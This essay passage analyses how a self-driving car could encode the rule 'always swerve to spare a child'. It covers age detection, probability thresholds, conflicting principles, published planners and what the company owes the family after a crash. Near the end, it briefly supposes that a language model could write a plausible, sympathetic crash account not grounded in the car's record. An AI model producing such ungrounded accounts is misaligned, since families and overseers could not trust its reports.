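Once the car has detected someone, height is the most obvious clue to age. A typical 5-year-old is about 110 cm tall and a typical American woman about 162 cm. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a person's height in the image is 2,000 times their real height divided by their distance. At 40 m the child is 55 pixels tall and the woman 81. The same woman at 59 m would also be 55 pixels tall, so the car must also measure the distance, which lidar does well. At a known distance of 40 m, an error of one pixel changes the estimated height by only 2 cm.

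Height therefore separates the 5-year-old from the 40-year-old easily, at least when both are standing in full view. It does little to identify the 17-year-old as a child, because a 17-year-old is usually as tall as an adult. A car relying on height would also misjudge the ages of adults with dwarfism, many of whom are about as tall as an 8-year-old, and of anyone who is crouching or using a wheelchair.

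The way a person walks is another clue to age. In 2017 researchers at Osaka University released side-view silhouettes of more than 60,000 people aged 2 to 90, and programs trained on them have estimated age with average errors of roughly six to eight years. That is accurate enough to tell a 5-year-old from a 40-year-old, though not a 17-year-old from a 22-year-old. But those people walked past a fixed camera, and a full walking cycle takes about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. When a child steps out from between parked cars, the car's sensors may not capture her full height or a second of her walking. Age estimates will therefore tend to be least reliable in the emergencies the child rule is meant for, and more reliable when the car has tracked a child on the pavement for several seconds and slowing down would still help.

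If the car mistakes an adult in the road for a child, the error harms the person on the pavement. Suppose the car correctly labels 95% of children and 95% of adults, and that 30 of every 1,000 pedestrians are children. It would label about 29 of those children correctly, but it would also label about 49 of the 970 adults as children. Nearly two-thirds of the pedestrians it labelled as children would therefore be adults. A car that swerved on the label alone would usually kill a bystander to spare another adult. With one adult on the pavement, swerving raises the expected deaths in the test case only from 0.90 to 0.95, but with ten it raises them to 9.5.

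Children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so a "child" label would be correct more often in real emergencies. If 30% of the people who run in front of cars were children, only about 11% of "child" labels would be wrong. The label's reliability therefore depends on the proportion of children among people in the road as well as on the camera.

### How probable it has to be

Since the car can only estimate whether a child will die, a rule without exceptions has to specify how likely the death must be before the rule applies. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) uses this problem to object to absolutist theories, which forbid some kinds of action whatever the alternatives. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Someone who believes that it is always wrong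 to kill an innocent person, but not a deliberate attacker, has to decide whether to shoot without knowing which he is. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) sets out the three answers that Jackson and Smith considered, each of which also raises problems for the child rule.

If the rule applied only when a child was certain to die, it would never take effect, because a car can never predict a death with certainty. It would not apply even in the test case, where the child has a 0.10 chance of surviving if the car brakes.

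The rule might instead apply whenever there is any chance of hitting a child. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that almost any action has some chance of being of almost any kind. A child might be inside a cardboard box in the road or one on the pavement, so the rule would forbid every path.

An engineer would get a similar result by giving a child's death an infinite penalty. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows why with a doctor who must choose between three drugs, which have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. An infinite penalty multiplied by any of these is still infinite, so the three drugs come out equally bad, although the third is the best. The planner likewise could not distinguish a path that was 90% likely to kill a child from one that was 0.001% likely to.

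The remaining answer is a probability threshold in between. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how an action can be entirely acceptable at a probability of 0.27 and strictly forbidden at 0.28. Jackson and Smith's main objection is that a threshold also gives inconsistent verdicts.

### Two figures at 4%

Suppose the child rule applies when the probability that a child will die is above 5%. Two figures are side by side in the road at dusk, and each has an independent 4% chance of being a child. Braking in a straight line would certainly kill both of them, and swerving would certainly kill three adults on the pavement. When the child rule doesn't apply, the car takes the path with fewer deaths, which here means braking.

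Taken one at a time, neither figure reaches the threshold, and the car brakes. But the probability that at least one of them is a child is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

or 7.84%. Taken together they exceed the threshold, and the car swerves and kills three people. The sentence "always swerve to spare a child" doesn't tell a programmer which calculation to use.

The same conflict arises when the figures appear on different days. Suppose that on each day, braking will kill one figure and swerving will kill two adults. The rule permits the car to brake on Monday and permits it to brake on Tuesday, but forbids braking on both days because that carries a 7.84% risk of killing a child. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which holds that if each of two actions is acceptable whether or not the agent performs the other, then performing both should be acceptable.

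One solution is to combine the risks from everything the agent does. Huemer argues that this has absurd results in criminal trials. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%. Likewise, a car that had braked instead of swerving for a figure with a 4% chance of being a child would later have to swerve for one with a 2% chance, because the combined risk would be 5.9%, above the 5% threshold. Combining the risks across the whole fleet seems even more natural, since one company decides how all its cars behave. But then a risk of only 0.1% per encounter would pass the threshold at the 52nd encounter, and after that the cars would have to swerve for almost anybody.

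### What the replies would have the car do

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither of the two figures in the road bears the combined 7.84% risk, so the car should compare each figure's risk with the threshold separately, and it brakes. It would still brake if there were 17 such figures, and enough people on the pavement that braking would kill fewer people than swerving, even though there would be about an even chance that at least one of the 17 was a child.

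Lee-Stronach objects that this works only if the duty is owed to particular people. If the duty is not to harm anyone, whoever they turn out to be, then it is the combined risk that matters. The child rule is worded to protect "a child" rather than a particular child, which suggests that the combined risk is the relevant one.

Huemer's objection seems more serious to me than the dispute about wording would suggest, because it concerns whom the car would kill.

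A rule that applies a 5% threshold to each figure separately forbids a path towards one figure who is 5.1% likely to be a child, but allows a path towards ten figures who are each 4.9% likely to be children. The second path has about a 39% chance of killing at least one child. Huemer gives the example of a soldier who must choose between a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person and the certain death of a million people in a city that a computer picks at random from ten. A rule of this kind would have the soldier kill the million, because each person in the ten cities has only a 10% risk of being killed.

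Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, instead proposes that the agent first rule out every option that is too likely to break the rule, then choose from the rest, for example by maximising expected utility. As Lee-Stronach reads him, Hawley counts the combined risk of killing a child, which is 7.84% for braking, so the car rules out braking and swerves into the three adults.

This gives a clear answer only if at least one option remains. The car can't be certain that the three people on the pavement are adults either. If each of them is also 4% likely to be a child, swerving carries an 11.5% risk of hitting a child, so the car eliminates that option too. Lee-Stronach describes a similar case with thirty patients, in which the best drug for each patient is 90% likely to suit them. Giving every patient their best drug is about 96% likely to harm at least one of them, so even a threshold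 of 95% rules it out, although any other treatment would be worse for the patients.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In their example, an absolutist holds that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. In Martin Smith's explanation of how the numbers can work, one headache counts as 1, two as 1½, three as 1¾ and so on, so the total never reaches 2. If a death counts as 2, no number of headaches outweighs it, and no value has to be infinite.

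To encode the child rule in this way, an engineer would have to put adult deaths in the place of the headaches. The three adults on the pavement then count as 1.75. Braking has three possible outcomes:

- Both figures are adults, with probability 0.9216, and their deaths count as 1.5.
- One is a child and the other an adult, with probability 0.0768, and their deaths count as 3.
- Both are children, with probability 0.0016, and their deaths count as 4.

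The expected total is about 1.62, which is less than 1.75, so the car brakes. It would swerve if each figure were more than about 8.5% likely to be a child. Above about 17%, it would swerve no matter how many adults were on the pavement. These thresholds follow from the values given to the deaths, so the engineer doesn't choose them directly.

Smith objects, however, that the method places different values on the wellbeing of different people. That may be tolerable for headaches, but here the third adult's death would count a quarter as much as the first. The weighting also depends on which deaths the engineer adds together. If the company kept one running total for its fleet, the hundredth adult's death would count for almost nothing. Lee-Stronach accepts that the defence needs a principled account of whether to assess single actions or whole sequences.

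Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a weak principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose a single figure has probability *p* of being a child, and that sparing a child is the best outcome and killing one the worst. If the figure is an adult, braking is better than swerving because it kills fewer people. The chance of an outcome at least as good as braking towards an adult is *p* if the car swerves and 1 − *p* if it brakes. Swerving therefore dominates only if *p* is at least 0.5.

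On this principle alone, the car could brake towards a figure who was 49% likely to be a child. Tarsney concedes that this threshold looks far too lax for serious prohibitions, and says that absolutists may add stricter principles. He also proposes judging each choice separately, which gives an odd result for the two figures. With the threshold at 5%, the car may brake if it could have steered around either figure alone, because it then faces two choices, each with a 4% chance that the figure is a child. If the figures are too close together for that, the car faces one choice with a 7.84% chance that at least one is a child, and it has to swerve. Tarsney accepts that a similar result in the skier case is extremely counterintuitive.

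### Comparing paths instead of using a threshold

Lee-Stronach traces the problem to theories that evaluate an option independently of its alternatives, as a hard constraint does. He proves that no such theory can meet three modest demands: it must forbid some actions that are merely risky, classify every action as permitted or forbidden, and never reject an option for one that is at least as bad in all circumstances and worse in some. Suppose the rule forbids braking because of the 7.84% risk, and the only other path would hit the same two figures and a toddler. Braking is clearly better, but the rule still forbids it.

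Lexical priority avoids the problem because it compares the paths. But the car would then swerve into the three adults even if each figure were only 0.01% likely to be a child. To prevent this, Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith both consider letting the agent ignore negligible risks, which requires someone to decide which risks are negligible.

Smith's answer is to measure a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how probable it is. Abnormality does not add up as probability does. If it would be very abnormal for either of two figures to be a child, it would be no less abnormal for at least one of them to be, so together they would not trigger a rule that neither triggered alone. This fits some ordinary judgements about driving, since a child in the road is normal outside a school and very abnormal on a motorway at 3 a.m. But a detector produces confidence scores, which an engineer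 would still need a way to convert into degrees of abnormality.

### Whether a threshold can give a full encoding

A program can fully encode the rule "swerve whenever the probability that a child will die is above 5%". Its engineers would have to specify whether the 5% applies to each figure, each path or the whole fleet, and what the car does when every path exceeds it. The program could then follow the rule in every situation the rule covers.

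A probability threshold for swerving still only partly encodes "always swerve to spare a child", because it leaves out some 5-year-olds whom the car has failed to recognise. An age limit for the word "child" also makes a vague rule precise, but any sensible limit includes all 5-year-olds. If the car's estimates are accurate, then over a thousand encounters with figures it rates as 4% likely to be children, it would brake towards about 40 children instead of swerving, and the engineers would know this in advance.

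No detector is perfect, so any program will sometimes make mistakes in recognising children, and it would be unfair to blame the encoding of the rule for those errors. But engineers do choose the threshold, which is how probable it must be that a figure is a child before the car swerves. Engineers who set it at 1% and at 20% could both say that their cars always spare children. Yet if a figure in the road had a 10% probability of being a child and three adults were on the pavement, the first car would swerve and the second would brake.

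A fixed threshold does keep one feature of a categorical principle, in that the number of adults makes no difference once the rule applies. Suppose braking will kill a single figure and swerving will kill every adult on the pavement. A scoring planner that counts a child's death as 21 adult deaths swerves towards two adults if the figure is more than 5% likely to be a child, but swerves towards eleven only if that likelihood is more than 50%. A fixed threshold of 5% applies in both cases, so the car may kill eleven people to spare a figure who is 94% likely to be an adult. Someone who would accept those deaths to spare a child she could see clearly may well refuse them for this figure. She can raise the threshold to 50%, but the car will then brake towards a figure who is 49% likely to be a child, even if there are only two adults on the pavement.

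## Deciding what to do when principles conflict

Even a car that recognised every child perfectly would meet situations in which the child rule conflicts with another principle, or with itself. There are four main conflicts, and each matches one of the cases used earlier to compare readings of the rule:

- With another child on the pavement, the rule conflicts with itself, because it protects both children and the car can spare only one.
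- With one adult on the pavement, as in the test case, it conflicts with the duty not to redirect harm onto a bystander.
- With ten adults on the pavement, it also conflicts with saving more people.
- With a wall ahead of the swerve and a child in the passenger seat, it conflicts with duties to the people in the car.

As before, braking kills the child in the road with probability 0.90, swerving kills each person on the pavement with probability 0.95, and hitting the wall kills the passenger with probability 0.40.

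### Whether there is a right answer to program

Philosophers call a situation a genuine moral dilemma if a person ought to do each of two things, cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. A choice between two terrible outcomes is not always a dilemma in this sense. If braking would kill one person and swerving would kill ten, most people would say that the car should brake. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard orders a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and threatens to have both killed if she refuses. This is a better candidate for a genuine dilemma because she has the same duty to each child, as the car does when there is a child on each path.

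The main argument against genuine dilemmas uses two principles. The first is that if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. The second is that if she ought to do something, she can do it. Together they imply that a mother who ought to save each of her two children can save both, but in the supposed dilemma she can save only one. So either one of the principles is false or she never had both duties.

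In 1965 the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the first principle. He also pointed out that people regret failing to fulfil a duty even when they are sure they acted for the best, which makes sense if that duty was still in force. The argument from regret is the weaker of the two, because Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels terrible, although he broke no duty.

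In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that consistent moral principles can still produce dilemmas. She compared such principles to the rules of a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules don't contradict each other, and the game can go smoothly for many rounds, but they conflict when a red ace meets a black two. She concluded that people should arrange their lives so that their duties rarely conflict. For a self-driving car, this means driving slowly past schools.

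If there are no genuine dilemmas, the test case has a right answer, and engineers can get it wrong. If genuine dilemmas exist, the case may have no right answer, and then nobody can criticise a program for choosing the wrong path. People can still criticise it for choosing unfairly or unpredictably, or for following a rule its makers kept secret. Whether dilemmas exist makes little practical difference when there is a child on each path and the risks are equal, because philosophers who deny dilemmas usually say the duty there is to save one child or the other, so either path is permissible.

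### A fixed order, or weights learned from cases

The simplest procedure is to publish a ranked list of principles in which each one always overrides those below it. In the test case, the car swerves if the child rule comes first and brakes if the duty not to redirect harm comes first. If there is a child on each path, the car brakes even with the child rule first, because braking carries slightly less risk.

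A single ranking of principles rarely suits every case, which is why Ross refused to rank his duties. A passenger's bruised arm should count for less than a child's life, but the passenger's life may not count for less. An engineer can handle this by splitting "protect passengers" into "protect passengers' lives" and "protect passengers from minor injuries", and ranking the rule about sparing the child between them. That works for this example, but the engineer had to judge the cases first and then write a ranking to fit them.

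In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts on cases, extending a method they developed for healthcare to other fields. In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each option on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. If the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, taking control scores two points higher on staying in lane and two points lower on autonomy, and the ethicist's verdict is to take control. The program starts with a principle that treats all options as equally good, then makes the principle stricter step by step until it matches every verdict.

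The program learned a five-clause principle from six such cases. Under the first three clauses, one option is preferable to another if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm. The other two deal with speeding and the driver's autonomy.

The Andersons did not design this principle for swerving, but it is easy to apply. In the test case, both paths hit somebody and only braking keeps the car in its lane, so the car brakes. The adult's claim to be left alone plays no part in that decision. If the pavement is empty, the principle favours swerving because it prevents harm and braking because it keeps the car in its lane, so the two options tie. None of the six cases required a choice between staying in lane and preventing harm. The Andersons expected more cases to refine the principle, and one new case would fix this fault.

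The test case is harder for them because they hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine can leave such decisions to a nurse, but the car will hit somebody even if no one decides what it should do. The program can at least show what ethicists disagree about, for example whether they see different duties in the case or weigh the same duties differently.

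Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four fields, and the ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used in training, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who always agreed with the program. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. This is a good result for a system trained on so few cases, but the Andersons expected ethicists to agree on these questions.

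### Sharing out the risk

A planner can also treat the conflict as a question of who should bear how much risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path, as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. It first looks for paths below a maximum acceptable risk. If there are none, as in the test case, it ignores comfort and speed and takes the path with the lowest cost in risk. The cost has three main terms, where *R* is a person's risk, *H* is the harm a collision would do to that person, and *n* is the number of people:

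- total risk: Σ *Rᵢ* / *n*
- inequality: the average of |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| over all pairs of people
- worst-off: (the largest *Hᵢ*)^γ, where γ is at least 1.

The harm estimate uses speed, mass and the angle and place of impact, and deliberately leaves out age. The table shows how the terms combine when only the child and the adult are counted, the collision is treated as certain (so harm and risk are the same number), and γ is 1. The last row adds an imaginary path that hits both people.

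| Path | Total risk | Inequality | Worst-off | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the child (0.90) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Swerve and hit the adult (0.95) | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.375 |
| Hit both (0.90 each) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

In the test case, all three terms favour braking. If a second child is in the road beside the first, the total-risk term favours swerving, but the worst-off term still favours braking. With equal weights, the car swerves.

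The last row is alarming because, with equal weights, the planner ranks hitting both people above hitting only the child, on the basis that hitting both is more equal. Including a passenger who is in no danger reverses the ranking, with sums of 1.80 for braking and 2.10 for hitting both, although nobody's risk has changed. Philosophers have long objected to equality as an aim because it can be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. An engineer could avoid the problem in this example by giving inequality less than half the weight of the other two terms.

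*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticizes Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports the objection that the planner's principles may directly oppose each other in some scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to public agreement, so the public would have to settle such conflicts.

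A fourth term reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger. The planner works out which areas a person can reach without breaking traffic rules, and a person hit outside them may count as responsible. Because the planner ignores age, this discount could also apply to a 5-year-old who ran into the road without knowing the rules. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount remove a person's risk from the calculation entirely, and they accept that responsibility is more complicated than any formula, as when a pedestrian runs into the street to escape a pursuer.

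Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner put the car in about as much danger as the selfish one did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, in clearly less. However, the total harm to people outside the car in simulated accidents was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They also switched the responsibility term off, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

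Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A driver who cannot see a self-driving car in her blind spot, for example, is less certain about what it will do than the car is about her. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that minimised risk only from the car's point of view, one that minimised it only from other road users' points of view, and one that used the average. The averaging planner put the car at 7% to 9% more risk than the first planner did, but reduced the risk to each of the others by 8% to 22%. The planner that minimised risk only from the others' points of view did worst overall, because it put the car in so much danger. So even someone who wants the lowest total risk has a reason not to ignore the passengers. However, the scenarios covered merges, junctions and motorway traffic, and none involved a choice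 between a child and an adult.

### Graded claims

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose what they call Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Everyone also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much the public wants to protect that kind of person. In their example, pedestrians up to 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other pedestrians and finally other passengers. A "moral profile" then balances the passengers against everyone else. They describe two:

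- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence, unless this puts the passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, unless this puts somebody with a higher valence at severe risk.

In the test case the passengers are safe on either path, so the car swerves to spare the child under both profiles. It does so even when that means swerving towards ten adults, because the theory does not add up people's claims. This procedure is therefore one of the few published ones that come close to fully encoding the child rule, at least for bystanders.

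It gives odd results when passengers are at risk. In a worked example, a car carrying three people can hit a young pedestrian, a wall or an oncoming vehicle. At 54 km/h, every collision exceeds the limit for severe injury, so the altruistic car protects its passengers and hits the child, while the egoistic car hits the wall. At 27 km/h, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the child. The limit for a frontal crash is an impact at 28 km/h, so an altruistic car would spare the child just below that speed and hit the child just above it.

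Evans and colleagues concede that their theory discriminates between people, and they quote the German commission's rule against doing so by age. They suggest that ranking people by vulnerability, such as whether they are walking or cycling, might be acceptable. The child and the adult in the test case would then have the same rank, so the car would compare the harm to each and brake. This version of the theory would therefore no longer contain the rule that the car must always swerve to spare a child.

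### Drawing lots

If neither person has a stronger claim, the car could choose at random. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one person or five others may flip a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance of being saved. In the test case, a coin flip leads to 0.925 expected deaths, against 0.90 for braking, an increase small enough for anyone who values equal chances to accept. With ten adults on the pavement, a coin flip leads to 5.2 expected deaths, which few people would accept.

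Defenders of a lottery can weight it by group size, so that the car swerves towards the ten adults with a probability of 1 in 11. The expected number of deaths falls to about 1.7, which is still nearly twice the figure for braking. Changing the odds also does not answer the adults' complaint that they were in no danger until the lottery included them. A lottery therefore fits better when everyone is already in the car's path, such as when two children are side by side and the car can miss only one.

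If a car chooses by lot which of two people to spare, an engineer would have to make it draw once and keep the result. A planner that drew again in every cycle would steer back and forth between the two paths and might hit both people.

The draw could also take place before any emergency. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective* (Yoo, 2023) proposes two types of self-driving car, one that gives priority to people outside the car and one that gives priority to people inside, and considers allocating the first type at random. Across the fleet, neither pedestrians nor passengers would always have priority. This wouldn't help in the test case, where the child and the adult are both outside the car.

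### Braking in lane

Gerdes thinks that traffic law already settles the question. He told Stanford HAI that the traffic code, court decisions and jury instructions express a social contract that drivers have developed over a century. The duty of care described earlier allows drivers to break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. A car may therefore cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if the other lane is empty, but not if somebody is coming. In the test case, the car brakes in its lane. Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should have nothing to fear from the car, and that no system can predict the outcome of a crash well enough to trade one person's life for another's.

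Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also wants braking to be the default. He is responding to a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who think a car may change direction to avoid greater harm but may not use a person as a means. In their example of using a person as a means, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians and can be stopped only by steering a small self-driving car, with a passenger inside, into its path. Hölzer replies that no explanation of why a car may do one but not the other has convinced many philosophers. He adds that Thomson, who made the contrast famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may divert the trolley.

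Thomson's change of mind is weaker support than it seems, because it concerned a bystander at a switch, whereas Foot had discussed the trolley's driver. Foot held that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. So a judge may not have an innocent man executed to prevent a deadly riot. The driver, however, will kill somebody whichever way he steers. His duties not to harm conflict, and he may choose the lesser harm. A self-driving car is much more like the driver than the bystander. On Foot's view, it may brake in the test case, where the risks are 0.90 and 0.95, but it may swerve if there are two children in the road. Gerdes would forbid that swerve.

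Another objection is that when a car brakes in its lane, whoever is in the road bears the harm, and children are more likely than adults to run into the road. Gerdes can reply that the same duty of care requires a reasonable speed and a safe distance, which protect children before the conflict arises. But this reply doesn't help when the car is already going too fast.

The table compares four procedures in the four conflicts. Ethical Valence Theory appears twice because the result depends on the profile.

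| Procedure | Another child on the pavement | One adult on the pavement | Ten adults on the pavement | A wall, with a child passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, children first | Brake | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, equal weights | Brake | Brake | Brake | Swerve |
| Ethical Valence Theory, altruist | Brake | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Ethical Valence Theory, egoist | Brake | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
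| Braking in lane | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |

The procedures agree only when the child rule conflicts with itself because there is a child in each path, and then only because braking is slightly less risky than swerving. If swerving were less risky, every procedure except braking in lane would make the car swerve towards the child on the pavement.

### Leaving the choice to a person

A company could let each owner settle the conflict. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that owners could turn from altruism through impartiality to egoism. The moral profiles in Ethical Valence Theory could serve as the knob's positions. Both profiles make the car swerve in the test case, so the setting would make no difference there. The setting matters when the passengers are at risk, as in the case with the wall.

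Even then, owners have a reason to choose badly. Suppose each owner who selects egoism reduces her own risk by one unit and increases the risk to others by two. Every owner gains by selecting it, whatever the others do, but if they all select it, each is on average one unit worse off. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used this kind of reasoning in 2017 to argue that the state should require one setting for everybody. A defender of choice could reply that owners should at least be free to accept more risk for themselves. That seems right for an adult alone in her car, but she has no right to accept more risk for a child in the passenger seat. A robotaxi also has no owner inside to make the choice.

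The car could also ask a human to take over when principles conflict. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver about ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop on its own. At 50 km/h the car travels 139 m in that time, and the child may be only 10 m ahead. In the test case, the car would hit someone before the driver could take over. Many robotaxis also have no driver.

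In one of the Andersons' six cases, a person is in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. The ethicist judged that the car should take control from the driver. Asking a human what to do makes more sense when the car can wait for an answer, for example when it has stopped behind a parked lorry and would have to cross a solid line to pass it.

### Training a car on people's ratings

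People could also teach a car how to resolve conflicts by rating its choices. *The Ethical Decision Head* describes a small test of this idea by a team at Stony Brook University in August 2026. The team wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. They described each scenario with 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The system could keep its course, swerve left or swerve right.

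Written rules determined the correct answers. In the utilitarian condition, the correct action was whichever hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. In the condition the team called Kantian, the correct action was always to keep course.

The system learned by trying actions and receiving rewards. Fixed safety rules supplied 30% of the reward, and a second network, trained to predict human preferences, supplied 70%. To train that network, two people from a college population with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. If the network scores two outcomes *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

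1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73%.

The team also wrote a penalty of −100 for swerving into a pedestrian, but left it off by default. With the penalty on, the system would keep its course in the test case however many children were in the road, because keeping course never incurs the penalty. The team justifies the penalty by saying that such a swerve uses the pedestrian as a means. But the swerve in the test case does not use the adult as a means, because it would spare the child just as well if the adult were not there.

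In the Kantian condition, the system learned to keep its course every time. The team treats this only as a check that the software worked, since a program that ignored the scenarios would do equally well. The utilitarian system trained with human feedback chose the correct action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. It cannot be a single score on the 40 test scenarios, since 36 correct answers would give 90.0% and 37 would give 92.5%.

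According to the team, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and the system learned these preferences faithfully. The errors fit this explanation only partly. The system never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right, and a dislike of redirecting harm should apply to both directions. In the caption to its graph of the rewards, the team attributes the decline to the second network overfitting to noise in the ratings, which suggests a more ordinary cause for the errors.

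A study this small can't show what people in general prefer, as the team acknowledges. The team also says it kept no statistics on how consistently its graders applied the written rules. Even for this one system, a score of 17 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 28% to 58%. The study does show that a system trained on ratings can end up far from the principle its designers intended, and that the designers can discover this by comparing its choices with written answers. The utilitarian answers counted pedestrians without giving children priority, so a company that wanted to teach a car the child rule through ratings would have to write its own answers.

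### What the company owes afterwards

Ross thought that a duty still matters after another duty has outweighed it. Someone who breaks a promise to help at an accident does the right thing, but should still make it up to the person he let down. A car cannot make amends, so the duty falls on the company that programmed it. The company owes the family of anyone the car hits an explanation of which principle it set aside and why.

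It can give a reliable account only if the car made a record at the time. The record should include the paths the planner compared, the estimated risk to each person on each path, the principle that decided the matter and the one it overrode. In the test case, a car that minimised total risk might store this:

    Brake: child 0.90, adult 0
    Swerve: child 0, adult 0.95
    Decided by: lowest total risk
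    Overridden: priority for children

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, designed a module that could produce part of such a record. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour satisfies the reasons of each person with a stake in it. In their simulation, a car follows a slow cyclist, and the module calculates scores for the cyclist, the driver and the policymaker who wrote the traffic rules. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road, and falls to 0.82 when the car is one metre over the line and 0.67 at two metres. If any score drops below a set limit, the module prompts the planner to look for another path.

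In a dilemma, searching again for a path would not help, because every path would leave somebody's score below the limit. The stored scores would still show whose reasons the car had overridden. Suryana and colleagues tested the module only on overtaking, and somebody would have to write new scoring formulas for a case with a child in the road and an adult on the pavement.

The Andersons' method lets a company explain why the car weighed the risks as it did, which a record of the risks alone does not. Each clause of a learned principle can be traced to the cases that produced it, so the company could tell the child's parents which clause made the car brake, which cases it came from and which ethicists had judged them. The parents might still reject the ethicists' verdicts. If the car had drawn lots, the company could show only that the draw was fair.

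The explanation also has to describe the calculation that determined what the car did. A language model could easily write a plausible and sympathetic account after the crash, but unless it worked from the stored record, nobody could tell whether the account was true. An end-to-end network stores no deciding principle to report, but its engineers could rerun the recorded scene with an adult in the child's place and tell the family whether the car would have done the same.
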